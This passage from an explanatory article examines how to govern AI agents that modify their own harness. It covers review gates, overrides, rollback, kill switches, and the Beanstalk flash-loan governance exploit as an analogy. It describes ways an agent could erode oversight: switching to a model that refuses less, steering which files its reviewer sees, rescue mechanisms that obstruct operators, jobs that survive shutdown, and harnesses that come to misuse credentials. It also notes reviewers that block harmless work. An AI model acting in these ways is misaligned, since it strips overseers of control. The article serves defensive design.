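2. The agent prepares a change, and a program runs fixed checks on matters such as version numbers and file size.
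3. The harness computes a hash of the change, which serves as its fingerprint.
4. A panel of several models reviews the change and can block it. If too few reviewers answer, the change cannot get a clean pass.
5. If the owner has chosen the *max* context setting, another reviewer examines the change against the whole codebase. In the *low* setting, the harness skips this step.
6. The harness computes the fingerprint again and abandons the change if the two differ.

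The second fingerprint stops the agent from getting approval for one version and then installing another. The panel compares each change with a "constitution", a file of principles. The harness reloads this file for every task, and the agent cannot replace it wholesale.

The agent cannot rewrite two of the system's controls. The first is a spending limit, which ordinary agent tools cannot raise. The second is the command `/panic`, which the owner can send through a private channel. A separate supervisor program reads the command before the agent does and ends all of the agent's processes.

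Razzhigaev and colleagues also discuss the risk that an agent that can choose which model it runs on could switch to one that is more capable or refuses less, without users seeing any change in the interface. Ouroboros therefore treats the choice of model as an audited setting. It also records that setting and the context setting with each reviewed change, so an investigator can later see which changes skipped the wider review.

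### Which of the owner's choices amount to overrides

The paper describes no command for releasing a single change that the panel has blocked. The owner overrules the gate through settings, which usually affect more than that one change.

| Owner's choice | Effect | Kind of intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Switching from *advanced* to *pro* | The agent may edit governance files, after review | An override of a whole class of blocks, until the owner switches back |
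| Choosing the *low* context setting | No change gets the whole-codebase review | A bypass of one reviewer |
| Assigning a different model to a reviewer | Every later verdict may change | A change to the gate itself |
| Rolling back | An earlier reviewed version returns without a new review | A stop |
| `/panic` | All processes end | A stop |

An owner might choose *low* to save money without seeing it as a safety decision. But only the whole-codebase reviewer examines how a change affects other parts of the system, where a small edit to a shared component can do most of its damage.

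Hope had made 1,522 reviewed attempts to edit itself by 6 August, and the panel had recently been blocking 63.5% of such attempts. Nobody can tell whether the panel is strict or merely obstructive without knowing how many of those blocks were correct. If the panel had blocked attempts at that rate throughout, about 556 would have passed, but the paper reports 1,085 self-modification commits. The panel may have blocked a smaller share in earlier months, or some commits may have come by another route, such as rollback.

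Razzhigaev and colleagues built the system they describe, and some of their records come from Hope. They report no recorded episode of resistance to shutdown, but don't say how often anyone tried to shut the system down. They studied a single line of development, and they acknowledge that reviewers built on language models can share blind spots with the agent. The paper's high benchmark scores come from frozen versions with self-modification switched off, so they don't measure how well these controls work.

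### Five edits that passed and a sixth that failed

A system can get worse even when every change its gate approves meets the gate's standard. *HarnessX* (Darwin Agent Team, June 2026) describes software that improves an agent's harness in rounds. One model studies the agent's failures, proposes an edit and criticises it. A fixed program then rejects any edit that makes the agent fail a task it previously solved.

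In one experiment, the agent handled simulated customer-service conversations for a telecoms company. In rounds 2 to 6, the system made five edits, each adding a reminder to the agent's rules. Compliance with the company's rules rose from 89.5% to 100% by round 4, then fell to 94.7% by round 6 as the reminders began to conflict. In round 7, the critic model flagged that all five edits were of one type, but approved a sixth reminder because its forecasts for the earlier ones had been mostly right and no task had been recorded as newly failed. Compliance fell to 80.7%. It recovered by round 9, after the system replaced the reminders with a different structure.

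The fixed check missed the gradual decline because of how it counted. The agent attempted each task twice, and the task counted as solved if either attempt succeeded. If s is the chance of success in one attempt, the chance that a task counts as solved is

1 − (1 − s)².

If s falls from 90% to 70%, this figure falls only from 99% to 91%, so the task will usually still pass. In another experiment, a single harness for 103 varied tasks peaked at 73.8% in round 4 and ended at 49.5% in round 15. When the system could keep separate versions for different groups of tasks, it ended at 87.4%.

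*HarnessX* measured task success, not safety. No person approved or overrode anything in the study, although the software can request human approval for risky edits. But a person judging overrides one at a time would be in the same position as the critic. When considering a sixth override, they would know only that the first five seemed to go well. They should instead compare the current system with the version from before the first override.

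The size of the test matters too. If an organisation tries 20 known dangerous actions on a changed gate and accepts the change when the gate blocks at least 16, a gate whose catch rate has fallen to 60% would pass only 5% of the time, while a gate still at 89% would pass 94% of the time. But detecting a fall from 89% to 86% with similar confidence would take about 1,300 actions. Ten such falls would bring the catch rate down to 59%, and after each one the gate could still pass a small test against the previous version. A test against a fixed standard would detect the decline once it was large enough.

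### Why a visible benefit is weak evidence

People who override a block on a change usually do so because the change fixes something, but the fix can damage something else. *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (2026) describes a system that replayed earlier cases to test rules an agent proposed for itself. The system rejected 383 proposals, of which 211 (55%) corrected the failure that had prompted them but made protected behaviour worse. A person who overrode the rejection whenever the fix worked would have accepted all 211. The replay tested at most two protected cases each time, so the true number of harmful fixes could be higher. Performance also declined as the agent accumulated rules that had each passed the test, much as it did in the telecoms experiment.

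Damage to one safeguard can also stay hidden because another safeguard still prevents the harm. In *Masked Erosion*, Liu and Long (2026) measured the harm done by agents under every combination of four written safeguards, and ran 411 improvement loops under ten kinds of gate. When two safeguards overlapped, deleting one caused almost no harm that the gate could observe. The gate then judged the deletion on task success alone, and the system gradually lost its spare protection. This loss caused harm when the same harness ran on a weaker model.

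The running example shows why a test would not detect this. Two independent checks that each catch 89% of dangerous actions together miss about 1.2% of them, or 0.12 in every 10,000 actions. One check alone misses 1.1 in every 10,000. These rates are so low that an ordinary trial would probably show no misses with one check or two.

So and colleagues found two ways to preserve the spare protection. A designer can freeze the safety text so that it cannot be edited, or test the system with one safeguard switched off at a time. Keeping the text unchanged may not be enough. In three runs of an existing optimiser called GEPA, the wording of every safety rule remained unchanged, but two of the three final harnesses misused credentials when run with a weaker model.

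### The Beanstalk emergency procedure

In 2022, an attacker used an emergency procedure to take over Beanstalk, a program on the Ethereum blockchain that issued a currency meant to stay worth one dollar. Holders of Beanstalk's voting tokens could approve changes to the program, and the program then installed them automatically.

In *Hack Analysis*, published by the bug-bounty company Immunefi, gmhacker.eth writes that an ordinary change could run only after voting had closed. Cyfrin, a security training company, describes this delay as protection against hasty changes to the code. The emergency route needed a two-thirds majority but let a change run after one day, while voting was still open. The attacker submitted a proposal to transfer the program's funds, waited a day, then borrowed more than $1 billion through a *flash loan*, which the borrower takes out and repays within a single transaction.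 The attacker used the loan to buy enough votes to pass the proposal, and the transfer ran before the loan fell due.

Beanstalk Farms' own statement, *Beanstalk Governance Exploit* (2022), confirms that the attacker used a flash loan against the voting procedure and took about $77 million of users' assets. According to the project leads' attack summary, quoted by The Paypers, the fault was the lack of a "flash loan resistant measure" of votes.

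The emergency route still required a waiting period and a large majority, but neither protected against votes that existed only at the moment of decision. The ordinary route was safe from this attack because voting closed before anything ran. Designers who shorten a delay need to check what other protections it provided.

Beanstalk Farms' *Beanstalk Community Multisig* (2022) describes the redesign. A change could still run after 24 hours with two-thirds support, but the new system counted the votes people held when the change was proposed. A group of people also had to check each change, and at least five of them had to sign before it could run. In an emergency, the group could pause the program or install a minor fix without a vote, but then had to report publicly to the community. Beanstalk's *BCM Process*, a later version of the rules, let the group deal with severe faults by removing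 functions. Emergency powers limited to pausing the program and removing functions are much harder to use for theft than the power to install new code.

### Rules for each type of change

*Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) recommends stronger checks for changes that last longer or spread further, especially changes to evaluators, shared components and the update procedure. The table applies this idea to overrides. Its rules are proposals that follow from the evidence above, and nobody has tested them as a set.

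| Type of change | What a wrong override can do | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary code | Cause faults in later work, though the gate still reviews the resulting actions | The code's owner may override, with a date on which the change reverts unless someone renews it |
| Permissions | Put new targets within the agent's reach | The owner of the affected system may override, for a limited time and only for the tool as reviewed |
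| The reviewer | Raise the miss rate for every later action and change | No immediate override; people outside the project decide after tests against a fixed standard |
| The log | Hide the evidence of other mistakes | No override that removes, pauses or narrows the record |
| The override rule | Give the wrong people power over all of the above | No emergency route; the change takes effect only after a delay |

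The first rule would have helped with the telecoms reminders only if someone had also compared the whole stack with the original version, and a renewal date is a natural time to do that. Otherwise, each reminder would probably have been renewed based on its own record alone.

Permissions need a separate rule because an agent can build a tool that does more than the agent is allowed to do. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (2026) recommends that creating a capability should not confer the authority to use it, and that grants should expire. An agent could therefore write a deployment script without gaining the right to run it on live systems. The paper says that revoking a grant when something it depends on changes is an open problem. For a single script, the harness could tie the permission to a hash of the file, so the permission lapses if the agent changes the file. This doesn't help if the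 agent changes another program that the script calls.

The rule for the reviewer has to cover the evidence the reviewer receives as well as its instructions, since a change to that evidence can affect its verdicts as much as a change to its prompt. Some of Hope's self-review tasks failed because the material was too long for the model, and Hope fixed this by selecting files according to how closely other code depended on them. The fix was useful, but it also let the agent influence which files a review would cover.

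Applying this strict rule to every adjustment would be a nuisance, so it helps to separate changes that tighten the gate from those that loosen it. In *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026), the component that proposes improvements can write only policy changes, such as a new threshold or a newly blocked category. A fixed program determines whether each change tightens or loosens the policy, regardless of how the proposer labels it. The program then tests the change in a pipeline that the system cannot modify. One change that passed lowered the threshold for notifying someone from 0.80 to 0.59.

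A program can check whether a new threshold tightens or loosens the gate, but it can't do the same for rewritten instructions. Each of the telecoms reminders looked like an extra precaution, yet the sixth lowered compliance. Changes that do tighten the gate can also cause harm, because people who see more false alarms learn to override them. Such changes could therefore take effect quickly but should still expire if nobody confirms them.

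Beanstalk directly tests the last rule, since its emergency route could change the rules themselves. A ban on emergency changes to those rules would have closed that route to the attacker only if it had also covered new code that moved funds. An ordinary company can use an equivalent of the redesign's counting rule. Only people who already had the authority to approve changes to the override rule when a change was proposed should be able to approve it, so that nobody can add an ally to the group after the proposal.

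### Rollback and everything built on the change

Suppose the engineer discovers after two weeks that the shorter instructions have weakened the reviewer. Restoring the old instructions takes seconds, but by then the weakened reviewer would also have approved other changes, roughly 94 of them at Hope's average of about 6.7 self-modification commits a day.

The engineer should proceed in this order:

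1. Pause further changes, so that the list stops growing.
2. Restore the old reviewer from a copy the agent could not edit.
3. List every change that the weak reviewer approved, along with later changes that build on one of these.
4. Run the restored reviewer on the whole list, and switch off whatever it rejects until a person has examined it.
5. Review the actions from those two weeks that are hard to undo, and replace any credentials that may have leaked.

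The third step depends on records that link each change to the reviewer version that approved it and to the code it builds on. Approval times alone are not enough, because a change made after the repair may still rely on a bad component from before the repair.

Beanstalk's later rules contain a limited version of re-review. If the signers have to make an emergency change while people are voting on another proposal, they must cancel the pending transaction and resubmit it afterwards. The signers can then check it against the program's new state, and the community does not have to vote twice.

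Some effects survive a rollback. *Layered Mutability* compares self-modification to a ratchet, because restoring an old file does not undo the memories that an agent formed while following the new one. If the agent noted under the new file that "deletions in the staging area need no approval", it may still act on that note after the rollback. The harness could label each memory with the file version that produced it, so that people can delete the suspect ones. A rollback also cannot undo a leaked password or a sent email, which is why *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* recommends separate authorisation and spending limits for actions with serious consequences.

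Ouroboros exempts rollback from review, but the earlier version may contain a weaker reviewer. If someone fixed a gap in the reviewer last week, rolling back to a version from before the fix reopens it. A safer design would store the reviewer and the permissions separately from the rest of the code, and treat any rollback of either as a loosening of controls.

### A stop that the system cannot edit

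People must be able to halt the system after any change to it, including changes they approved by mistake. A stop command written into the agent's own code does not guarantee this, because an edit made for some other purpose could break the command, and people might not notice until an emergency.

Ouroboros shows how this could happen without hostile intent. In one episode, nearly all of Hope's unsaved work was deleted, which triggered a rescue mechanism before the operator had reset the system. Such a mechanism is useful, but it could interfere with an operator who wants to remove the agent's work. Razzhigaev and colleagues conclude that rescue mechanisms may evolve with the agent, but the power to halt, replace or roll back the system must stay with the supervisor program.

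Ending the agent's processes may also leave jobs it has scheduled on another company's server running until they finish or lose access. To stop the agent completely, staff must therefore revoke its credentials too, from an account the agent cannot use. Staff should test the stop after each major change, on a copy of the system if halting the live one would be costly.

A spending limit is a useful second stop because it works when nobody is watching, though it would not stop a harmful action that costs little. Hope's models cost about $690 a day on average, so a daily limit of $1,000 would halt a runaway process within hours.

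### Who reviews changes to the review rules

If a second reviewer checks changes to the first, something has to check changes to the second, and however many reviewers are added, changes to the last one go unchecked. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* also warns that using a different verifier does not ensure independence. Two reviewers built on similar models may miss the same flaw.

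The series has to end in something the system cannot change. In *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems*, this is the fixed pipeline. In Ouroboros, it is the supervisor program and the owner's private channel. The Ouroboros constitution adds some protection, because the agent cannot delete its first five principles and any change to the limits of review first requires a separate review of the plan. The people who control the servers and accounts can still change anything, so the protection is only as good as their procedures, such as approval by two people who do not defer to each other.

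People will sometimes need to change the fixed part, and the existing rules should govern that decision. If a proposed reviewer could help approve itself, one that approves everything would pass. The people deciding should also test the version that will actually run. After the Beanstalk attack, the auditor Omniscia said the deployed code differed from the code it had audited, but the developers disputed this, according to Blockworks' *Algo Stablecoin Protocol Beanstalk Cut Down by Governance Hijack*. A fingerprint like the one in Ouroboros would show whether the two versions matched.

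### When the gate itself is wrong

An automated reviewer that no human can overrule may entrench its own errors. If it wrongly treats every change to its instructions as an attack, it will block the change that would fix this fault. According to Beanstalk's documentation, its community expected to remove governance eventually. That would end attacks through voting, but it would also leave nobody able to fix any remaining bugs.

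The rules above avoid this by forbidding an immediate override of the reviewer but allowing a slow one. People can still halt the agent at once, so a faulty gate need not do harm while they decide whether to override it. The reviewer's verdict is evidence in that decision but cannot block it.

The slow route also delays changes that would reduce false alarms. At 10,000 actions a day and the 0.4% false-alarm rate from auto mode's first release, the gate blocks about 40 harmless actions a day. If the delay to each blocked action does harm D, waiting a week for a change that would have removed all these false alarms does 280D of harm. A harmful change like the one in the example, left in place for two weeks, causes about 41 extra misses. If the harm H from each miss is fifty times D, those misses do 2,030D of harm. Assuming the slow route stops every harmful change and harmful changes bring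 no benefit, it is worthwhile if more than about 12% of the requested changes are harmful. If H is only five times D, the threshold rises to 58%, and a faster route with an automatic expiry would probably be better.

These thresholds depend on invented rates of use and repair, and a week's delay could be far more damaging during an outage. In that case, the engineer can use emergency access for the one deploy that the gate is blocking, and somebody can test later whether the reviewer needs changing.
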